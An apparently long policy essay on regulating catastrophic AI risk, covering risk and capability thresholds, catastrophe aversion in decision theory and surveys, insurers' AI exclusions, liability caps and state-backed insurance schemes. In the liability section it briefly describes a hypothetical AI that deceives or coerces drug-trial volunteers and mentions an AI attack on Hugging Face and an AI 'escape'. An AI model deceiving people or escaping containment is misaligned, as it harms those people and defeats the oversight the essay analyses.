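In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. After testing, the company could no longer rule out that the model could give a novice substantial help with chemical or biological weapons, though it hadn't established that it could. It tightened its protection against theft of the model and added measures to block a narrow range of weapons-related requests. It didn't need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

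A capability threshold is thus based on a hazard, whatever its probability. Anthropic went further by acting on a hazard it only suspected. This is reasonable when a developer can't easily undo a mistake. For instance, adding protection after someone steals a model won't get it back.

Chemical regulators also use rules that don't involve probabilities. HSE expects companies to follow good practice whatever their risk estimates show, so a machine with dangerous moving parts needs a guard even if it runs for only a few minutes. HSE also notes that Britain's limits on harmful substances in workplace air were expressed as concentrations rather than probabilities of harm. Touzet and colleagues examined five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five similarly combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for the rest.

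AI developers still find it harder to provide such guarantees. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a tank will burst, but developers train a model on data without specifying its internal workings. They can test whether it refuses a dangerous request, but they can't yet prove that it always will. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

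### Are the probabilities too weak?

Critics of risk thresholds can fairly object that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. In the biological example, the estimate of one capable group every five years might be badly wrong. If the true figure is between one every fifty years and one every year, the increase in ability allowed without safeguards ranges from 5 percentage points to 0.1. The British line for 1,000 deaths would allow an increase of only 0.005 points, which is far too small for any realistic test to detect.

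Chemical engineers can't observe such rare events directly either. A regulator would need about 15,000 plant-years without an accident of that size to show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a type of plant has such accidents less than once in 5,000 plant-years. Engineers instead estimate the frequency by combining the recorded failure rates of valves, pumps and alarms. AI has few comparable records, and they go out of date as models change.

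HSE faced a similar objection over nuclear power, where many experts thought the risks were too uncertain to quantify. It published an account of the risks anyway because it believed the public ought to have one. This precedent supports publishing estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't make them as reliable as nuclear ones. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and for now they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. An estimate above a threshold might oblige a company to notify its regulator or carry out more tests.

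Even a poor estimate can be good enough when it is far from the limit. The second chatbot exceeded the British criterion a hundredfold, so it would still fail if the estimated frequency were ten times too high. An estimate close to the limit is much less useful, and a regulator would do better to ask for more evidence than to treat it as a pass.

Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step of an attack, so that no single expert can easily sway the result. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set beforehand. An audit is probably the stronger protection, because a company that chooses its own experts can still choose ones who are likely to give low estimates.

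### Do capability thresholds restrict too much?

Koessler and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that a developer who considers only the hazard and ignores its likelihood may be too cautious and set thresholds too low, because other things can prevent the harm. A model that could help design a toxin adds little risk if only vetted laboratories can use it, and restricting it may deprive medical researchers of a useful tool. HSE recognises the general problem and expects companies to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, not every conceivable hazard.

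The harm from excessive caution depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers a filter on a few kinds of request, a mistake inconveniences few users, and the developer can relax the filter when better evidence arrives. A ban needs much stronger grounds. HSE notes that British law has banned few substances or processes outright, and one of them is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. To reduce lead poisoning in potteries, the law banned the most dangerous glazes but allowed safer ones, so the industry could continue.

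Capability thresholds can also restrict too little. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they are poorly suited to risks that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. The same is true of the danger created when many people rely on one system. The corrupted update gives the medical chatbot no new ability, so it would cross no capability threshold, however many people it injured. To catch it, a regulator would have to ask how many people could be harmed at once, and how often.

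## Whether a disaster is worse than the same deaths one at a time

The Dutch guideline for chemical plants penalises a company for concentrating expected deaths in one accident instead of spreading the same number over several. Decision theorists call the preference behind such a rule catastrophe aversion. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that it conflicts with another attractive aim, sharing risk equally.

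### Keeney's theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob together face 0.2 expected deaths. If Ann bears all the risk, she has a 0.2 chance of dying and Bob has none, so they cannot both die. If each has an independent 0.1 chance of dying, the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.2, Bob 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ann 0.1, Bob 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

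Equal sharing makes it slightly more likely that nobody dies, but it also creates a chance of losing both. The same happens with other numbers. If Ann's risk is p, Bob's is q, and a planner moves d of the risk from Ann to Bob, the chance that both die rises by d(p − q − d), which is positive as long as d is smaller than the original gap between their risks.

To see what a preference for sharing implies, let u(n) be the value of an outcome in which n people die. A planner who prefers the equal risks must think that

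0.81u(0) + 0.18u(1) + 0.01u(2) > 0.80u(0) + 0.20u(1),

which simplifies to

u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2).

The first death must therefore count for more than the second. Keeney proved more generally that anyone who ranks risks by the number of deaths and favours sharing risk equally must be "risk prone", meaning they prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a certain number with the same average. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the certain number, so a planner who ranks risks by the number of deaths cannot both favour equal sharing and be averse to catastrophe.

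*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) points out that the proof assumes individual risks are independent, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If one shared cause would kill both Ann and Bob, each still has a risk of 0.1, but the chance of losing both is also 0.1, ten times what it is when their risks are independent. If they instead draw lots for who takes the whole risk of 0.2, each has a risk of 0.1 before the draw and they can never die together. The lottery avoids Keeney's conflict, but it is seldom possible, and people living near a chemical plant, for example, can't draw lots to decide who is exposed to a gas leak.

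### Equal chances or a shared fate

A lottery can give Ann and Bob equal chances of survival and still leave one dead and the other alive. Some economists count this unequal outcome as bad in itself. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) compares these economists' theories using an example from Peter Diamond, in which a coin toss decides who lives.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
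|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Fair draw | Only Ann lives | Only Bob lives |
| Fixed victim | Only Ann lives | Only Ann lives |

Each policy kills one person on average. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's expected welfare, is therefore indifferent between them. Standard cost-benefit analysis also rates them equally, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum per life, about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. A planner who gives priority to the people with the worst prospects would reject the fixed victim, because Bob has no chance of surviving. But this planner can't choose between the shared fate and the fair draw, since both give Ann and Bob an even chance.

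Two newer rules do distinguish between them, and they disagree. Fleurbaey's rule from 2010 replaces each unequal outcome with the equal level of welfare that would be just as good. Let life be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose that taking square roots expresses the priority given to the worse off. An outcome in which one person lives and the other dies is then worth

[(√1 + √0)/2]² = 0.25.

The fair draw produces such an outcome whichever way the coin lands, so it is worth 0.25. The shared fate is worth 1 after heads and 0 after tails, or 0.5 on average. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has a reason to accept the more catastrophic policy.

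Bommier and Zuber's 2008 rule allows for catastrophe aversion. In this example, it gives the shared fate a value of 1 − ε/2, where ε is a constant, and the other two policies a value of 1. If ε is positive, the planner avoids the shared fate. But the rule values the fixed victim policy the same as the remaining one, so it doesn't account for whether Bob had a chance of surviving.

A serious drawback of this kind of catastrophe aversion is that it can make everyone's prospects worse. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the shared fate improves so that both people live with a probability of 51%. Its value is then 0.51 × (2 − 0.2) = 0.918, still below 1, so the planner would choose the fair draw. Ann and Bob would each have only a 50% chance of living, although both would prefer 51%. According to Rheinberger and Treich, many scholars also see it as a drawback that, under such rules, the welfare of people whom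 a policy doesn't affect can change whether the policy is chosen.

### Justifying a risk to each person

It would be hard to justify to Ann why the planner gave her the lower chance, and contractualists judge the policy by whether it can be justified to her. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, as *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) summarises it, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. Small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one, so sparing any number of people a headache never justifies letting one person die.

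Scanlon's idea needs to be extended to cover risky acts, because nobody knows in advance who will have a complaint. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes judging each person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known, a view called ex ante contractualism. Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.

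If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safer one 8. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine even though about 1,000 children will die, because doctors can truthfully tell every family that they did what was best for that child.

If the failures instead coincide, there is a 0.1% chance that the whole supply is useless and all million children die, and otherwise they all live. Each child's prospect is still worth 9.99, so no child has a stronger complaint than before. If only such complaints matter, there is no reason to prefer the scattered deaths to the small chance of all of them dying.

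Scanlon's original approach, which considered the complaints people would have once the outcome was known, doesn't support catastrophe aversion either. With independent failures, some child will almost certainly die and have the strongest possible complaint, while with a shared failure there is a 99.9% chance that no child will. If the likelihood of a complaint matters, as Rüger thinks it should, the shared failure could even look better. Scanlon has since changed his position and credits Frick's argument.

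Rüger argues against Frick's view with a hostage case. A villain has put 26 people in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, slightly disfiguring the people inside. If everyone can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. Each hostage's prospect is then worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view implies that the person in the ordinary box should die. Rüger finds it implausible that painting the boxes opaque could change who should be spared, and argues that Frick's view lets small harms to many people outweigh one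 person's death after all.

Large numbers are also a problem for Frick's view. Suppose a mine's owners can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, who faces certain death and so has the strongest claim. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and the same reasoning would still favor rescuing Jones. Frick concedes that this goes too far and allows the total loss of life to count as a separate consideration. Rüger replies that supporters of the older view could make the same exception whenever their theory had an unwelcome implication.

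Other philosophers also doubt that individual prospects can settle every question about risk. Fried (2011) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that nobody can regulate ordinary risky conduct without trade-offs in which the number of people affected matters. John (2014) concludes in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not be a complete ethics of risk. Suikkanen would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

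These replies allow the number of deaths to matter, but not yet their timing. A planner who accepts that 20 expected deaths outweigh one can still treat an explosion that kills 20 miners like 20 separate accidents that kill one miner each. The best contractualist argument for treating them differently is probably that a disaster also harms its survivors. If the explosion would close the town's only clinic, everyone who depends on it has worse prospects and a personal reason to object. Frick's method can count that reason without giving any weight to the mere fact that the deaths happen at the same time.

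### What people choose in surveys

If the public thought that simultaneous deaths were worse than separate ones, a regulator might have a democratic reason to give them extra weight. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25–30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate Underground accidents. As Rheinberger and Treich report, only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

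The results did suggest valuing safety on the Underground well above safety on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes found that large accidents contributed nothing to this premium, which came entirely from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility. Underground passengers depend on the operator and have less control than drivers, who can slow down in fog.

Students gave similar answers in a study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. Several hundred of them chose between reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person and reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

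Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from such studies. Thirteen indicate catastrophe acceptance, a preference for concentrating the same expected deaths in fewer, larger events. Three indicate catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Several of the experiments also measured something else, so the count is weaker evidence of catastrophe acceptance than it appears.

Fairness is one such confounder. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, whose risk would fall to 5% while the southerners' stayed at 15%. All but one chose equal doses. By Keeney's reasoning, equal doses are only slightly more catastrophic, because the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 instead of 2.96. The participants' choices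 also matched their judgments of fairness almost perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike unequal risks, but it only weakly supports the idea that they would accept a disaster.

In a more direct test of Keeney's conflict, participants judged whether a group of 100 people should sacrifice one unidentified member or each take an independent 1 in 100 risk of dying. If they share the risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982), 100 of the 118 participants approved of the sacrifice, displaying catastrophe aversion. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk. Both samples were small and the results conflict, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

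Wording can also reverse the answer. In a well-known problem by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme results in exactly 400 deaths, while the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everybody does. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain result when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. When Druckman later described the outcomes both ways, 43% chose the certain result, about halfway between his figures for the two one-sided versions. A regulator could therefore get public support for either answer by rewording the question.

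Choice experiments, which ask people to choose repeatedly between policies with different features, suggest that the type of hazard matters too. In 2006 Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when the policies concerned nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, and their participants paid more attention to the size of an accident than to its probability. In 2010 Rheinberger found the opposite for roads. Participants treated an accident with N deaths as roughly as bad as N^0.84 separate deaths, so a crash that killed six people counted as about 4.5 separate deaths. People may dread a reactor because it is unfamiliar and outside their control, so the nuclear result may not be due to the number of deaths alone.

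Officials don't always agree with the public. In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues, ordinary people preferred to prevent frequent accidents that kill one person each. Among public administrators, about 40% prioritized small accidents, 40% prioritized large ones, and the rest had no preference. An earlier study of 22 senior French administrators found strong catastrophe aversion, but all were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their own duties.

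People probably seem to accept disasters partly because they fail to imagine so many deaths. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that people become less sensitive to each additional life as the numbers grow, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. This would explain why 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100, but it doesn't justify treating them that way. Participants in Rheinberger's study also said a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. Chance doesn't excuse a planner who could have removed the cause of the large accident.

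Experiments with real money avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, but they can't involve deaths. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that was independent of other people's losses than against one that others would suffer at the same time. People seem to mind a loss less when others share it, which is again the opposite of catastrophe aversion. However, a finding about losing a few euros may not apply to losing a town.

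Most of the survey questions involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants in Britain and the United States, 2,507 in total, to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst outcome but saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% deaths than between 80% and 100%. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question concerned zebras instead of humans, when humanity died out through sterilisation instead of killing, or when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences. Participants had apparently focused on the immediate deaths and suffering and given little thought to what would follow.

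### Reasons for giving disasters extra weight

Simultaneous deaths might be worse than the same deaths one at a time either because their happening together is bad in itself (an intrinsic reason) or because it causes further harm, for example by leaving the injured without treatment (an instrumental reason).

Rheinberger and Treich note that the US president and vice-president travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. If each flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing (an invented figure), flying separately would reduce the chance of losing both from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, but nearly double the chance of losing at least one. This is sensible because the country needs someone to take over if the president dies.

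The economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which the opposite is sensible. Four relatives must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they split up, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-quarters chance that all survive and a one-quarter chance that all die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. Anyone who believes that simultaneous deaths are intrinsically worse has to say that the family has a reason to split up, but that avoiding bereavement matters more. A simpler explanation is that the family has no such reason, and the effect on survivors explains both cases.

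In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes a remote village that has only two doctors and would struggle to recruit others. One policy is certain to kill one of them. Another would kill both or neither, with equal probability. Losing both would be a catastrophe for the village, so there is good reason to choose the policy that kills one. But if the two were retired neighbours with no patients, most of that reason would disappear.

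The clearest instrumental reason to consider a disaster worse is that it can overwhelm hospitals, which raises the number of deaths. Suppose that 300 people are injured, and that 5% of those treated promptly die, compared with 30% of those who have to wait. If the injuries are spread over a month, a hospital that can treat 100 people a day will lose about 15 patients. If they all occur on one day, five of the 100 people treated promptly die, as do 60 of the 200 who wait, for a total of 65 deaths. A comparison that holds the number of deaths fixed leaves out this effect.

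Communities and institutions can also fail when they lose too many people at once. A town can replace a teacher each year, but perhaps not all its teachers in one week. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this reasoning to a whole country, comparing a one in a million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. The survivors would have to manage without most of the people who grow food, run power stations and enforce the law.

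Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff give another instrumental reason. They argue that an accident matters partly as a signal of future trouble, so no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture its impact. A leak at a new type of reactor might kill nobody and still be worse news than a bus crash that kills 30, if it reveals a fault in every reactor of that type. The bus crash would be more worrying if it revealed faulty brakes across a whole fleet. The signal's value depends on what people learn about the cause and whether they act on it.

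Concentrated losses can also have better side effects than scattered ones, because a sudden disaster can attract investigators and money that the same deaths spread over a year would not. Austria observed two days of national mourning after a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but Stefánsson remarks that few would call that a catastrophe. Planners therefore have to look at the particular case before deciding that concentrating the deaths makes things worse.

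A defender of intrinsic reasons could set a threshold of badness and apply a more cautious rule to any outcome beyond it. Stefánsson explains two difficulties with this, using the philosopher Martin Peterson's definition of a catastrophe. First, whether 155 road deaths cross the threshold depends on whether they count as one outcome. They might if they all resulted from one decision to raise the speed limit, but not if they had separate causes. Second, Peterson proved that aversion to catastrophes defined this way violates principles of rational choice weaker than those of standard decision theory. Some philosophers would reject even these weaker principles for extreme cases, so the proof doesn't settle the matter.

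The surveys give the intrinsic reason little support. Participants usually had to consider a choice in isolation, with fixed numbers of deaths and no effects on anyone else. An intrinsic preference should have been easiest to see under those conditions, but most people didn't show one. This design also meant that the surveys hardly tested the instrumental reasons. Those reasons still stand because they rest on facts about hospitals, communities and institutions that investigators can check.

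Regulators who accept this should count the additional harms directly where they can. A steep F-N limit is a crude substitute because it ignores how well the community could cope, and using both would count the harm from overwhelmed hospitals twice. Direct counting also helps when nobody knows the probabilities, since a health ministry can still find out how many patients its hospitals could treat in a day. Stefánsson points out that Keeney's approach needs exact probabilities, which nobody has for the risks from artificial intelligence or geoengineering, so it can't classify those risks as catastrophic.

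## Insurers' AI exclusions: losses that cannot be pooled

Insurers have a practical reason to fear a disaster more than the same losses spread over many years, because a disaster forces them to pay all the claims at once. From late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to stop covering harm from AI under ordinary business policies.

### What the insurers asked for

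Until then, most business policies didn't mention AI. If a company's chatbot defamed someone, the company's general liability policy might well pay, because no clause excluded the claim. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Twenty years earlier, insurers had a similar problem with hacking and data breaches, which they were covering without having priced the risk. They responded by excluding such losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

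AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the first insurers to apply to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies. The Financial Times revealed their requests in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Berkley proposed to exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase.

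In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on, introduced three optional AI exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes their scope.

| ISO form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
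| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a firm's products and completed work |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". The definition is broad enough to cause disputes. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. The system only sorts good parts from bad ones, and a court might have to decide whether "pass" is a response under ISO's definition.

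PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, relaying The Information's reporting, says that states approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. Travelers was among the applicants, it says. The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* reports that those two companies' requests were approved.

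Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, found a lower approval rate of just over 41% between January and late April, but a refusal rate below 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents. The two counts probably cover different filings, and many of those in Insuraviews' count were presumably still pending. Regulators who refused filings objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with new state AI laws, and clauses that would free the insurer from defending its client in court.

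Insurers often file forms to keep their options open, so an approved exclusion may go unused. In July, Joe Lam of ISO's parent company Verisk, who helped write the three forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in September, with most insurers still silent on AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

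In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often just adds a step to a familiar kind of loss and can't be separated from the other causes. If a warehouse burns down after an AI system misreads a temperature sensor, for example, the loss is still a fire loss. Lam's reply, in effect, is that an underwriter who can't exclude AI may refuse to insure the business at all.

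### Why separate losses can be pooled

Insurers worry most about systemic, correlated losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. An example with invented figures shows why these are so much more expensive to cover. Suppose an insurer sells policies that each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. In any year, each policy costs the insurer either nothing or $1 million, and the average is $10,000.

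Pooling makes total claims predictable. With 10,000 policies and independent claims, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, and in 199 years out of 200 (the standard used in European solvency rules) it will have no more than about 127. If premiums cover the expected $100 million, the insurer needs about $27 million of its own capital for a bad year, or $2,700 per policy. An insurer with only 100 such policies would need about $30,000 per policy. The larger pool needs less capital per policy because one client's losses rarely coincide with everyone else's.

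Now suppose that all 10,000 clients rely on the same AI model, and a fault in it causes all of them to claim once in a hundred years on average. Each client still has a 1% chance of a claim each year, and the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the claims are now correlated, as the robotaxi failures were, so the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion when the fault occurs. To meet the one-in-200 standard, it needs $9.9 billion of capital beyond the premiums, more than 350 times as much as before. Selling more policies doesn't reduce the $990,000 of capital needed per policy, because each new client adds another claim when the fault occurs.

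If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting the capital at risk, the premium is about $10,200 when claims are independent and about $89,000 when they coincide. Hardly any business would pay $89,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Complete dependence on one model is an extreme case. But even if the fault affects only a tenth of the clients and the remaining claims are independent, the insurer needs about $990 million, roughly 37 times the original amount.

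Insurers can cover hurricanes, which damage thousands of buildings at once, because a storm in Florida doesn't hit Japan. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, can therefore pool the risks of the two regions. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause claims in both regions on the same day.

The existence of losses that cannot be pooled does not justify excluding every AI claim. A defamatory paragraph from one company's chatbot is an ordinary, separate loss that an insurer can pool, yet CG 40 47 excludes it along with the disasters. An insurer could instead cap the total it will pay for all claims that stem from the same fault. The cap would be harder to administer, since someone would have to establish that thousands of claims had one cause, but businesses would stay covered for the losses that insurance handles well.

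### Who still sells cover

Other insurers sell AI cover instead of excluding it. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, and startups including Armilla and Corgi sell separate AI liability policies, PYMNTS reports. Their limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year. Low limits are one way to cap the losses from correlated claims. An insurer with 200 policies limited to $5 million each can't lose more than $1 billion, even if every client claims at once. Some British insurers now state explicitly that their main commercial policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

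Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, expects the market to end up with both exclusions and separate AI cover. Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*, reports that he also foresees certification standards for the use of AI, which would help underwriters tell careful clients from careless ones. Insurers could then charge careless firms more, giving them an incentive to improve that a blanket exclusion removes. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues for that approach over exclusion.

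Certification would do less to protect against a fault in a model that many companies share. A hundred careful companies that all use one model remain exposed to its next bad update, and none of them can inspect it. The developer is better placed to prevent the fault, and would have more reason to do so if it had to pay for the losses.

### When the loss is larger than the firm

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A developer that cared only about money would refuse to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, although the safeguard would prevent five times that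 amount in expected harm.

Requiring developers to buy liability insurance could close part of this gap, but no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss either. The threat of a lawsuit also can't deter developers from risking the very worst disasters, because there would be no court left to award damages or no living claimant to seek them. Lawsuits over single deaths may face other difficulties, but the courts still exist and someone is usually alive to sue.

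The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if courts can't make a developer pay after a catastrophe, they should make it pay beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with that flaw might have done irreparable damage.

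In the trillion-dollar example, ordinary liability falls short by $900 million a year. If smaller accidents with the same underlying cause occur about once in ten years, punitive damages of $9 billion per accident would add the missing $900 million to the developer's expected yearly cost. Weil would make the damages highest where precautions that could have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one.

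These are "near misses" only in a loose sense, because someone has to be harmed before anyone can sue. OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face could qualify because it had a victim with a claim. The September escape also revealed a failed barrier, but it would not qualify unless a victim comes forward.

American law would have to change considerably. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. If the injured volunteers received $10 million, the limit would be around $90 million, a hundredth of what the example requires. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, facing the same difficulties as chemical regulators but with less data. Punitive damages on this scale would also give a developer a strong reason to hide its accidents,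 so the proposal would work much better alongside a legal duty to report them.

Even so, Weil's approach has an advantage over waiting for the catastrophe, because the developer pays while it is still solvent and there is still time to change the design.

### Two programmes with the state behind them

The United States has several arrangements for losses that private insurers would not carry alone, and two of them are possible models for AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents. Each power plant site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. Congress extended the law in 2024 for another 40 years.

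This arrangement pools the risk after an accident, so nobody has to keep $16 billion idle. It also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. AI developers could set up a similar pool, but with only a handful of companies, each would have to contribute far more than each of the 95 reactors does. The cap is a serious weakness because it removes the deterrent against larger losses, just as bankruptcy does. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, many times $16 billion.

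The terrorism programme began with exclusions much like those for AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers started to drop terrorism from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the federal government to sharing the largest losses. Under the 2019 renewal, which runs to the end of 2027, the government contributes once insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would bear the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The programme does not cover insured losses above $100 billion a year.

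The US terrorism insurance programme wouldn't pay for an AI accident, because it covers only acts by people who mean to coerce the public or the government. Congress could create a separate programme for AI, but it would need to include safety requirements. An office landlord can do little to prevent a terrorist attack, whereas an AI developer chooses how carefully to test and isolate its models, and would have less reason to be careful if taxpayers bore most of the loss.

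Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that public money is as easy to justify for AI as for vaccines or renewable energy, which more clearly benefit everyone. Tran also points out that AI harms cross borders, and that courts and insurance markets differ greatly between countries. Suppose a clinic in Southeast Asia uses a medical chatbot built on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can probably hold the clinic responsible, but the American company's liability is unsettled. A national programme modelled on either American law might leave the patients out.

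### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

Insurers can at least study disasters that have never happened. In 2024 the terrorism programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent version of this exercise for advanced AI.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. They think AI poses a deeper problem than Knight's uncertainty, because much of the list of possible events is missing. Analysts who rely on experience add to the problem by assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible, a mistake Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

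The proposed remedy is to deliberately imagine events that no one has yet imagined. A public or private agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with named places, actors and turning points. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and starts again with a new story.

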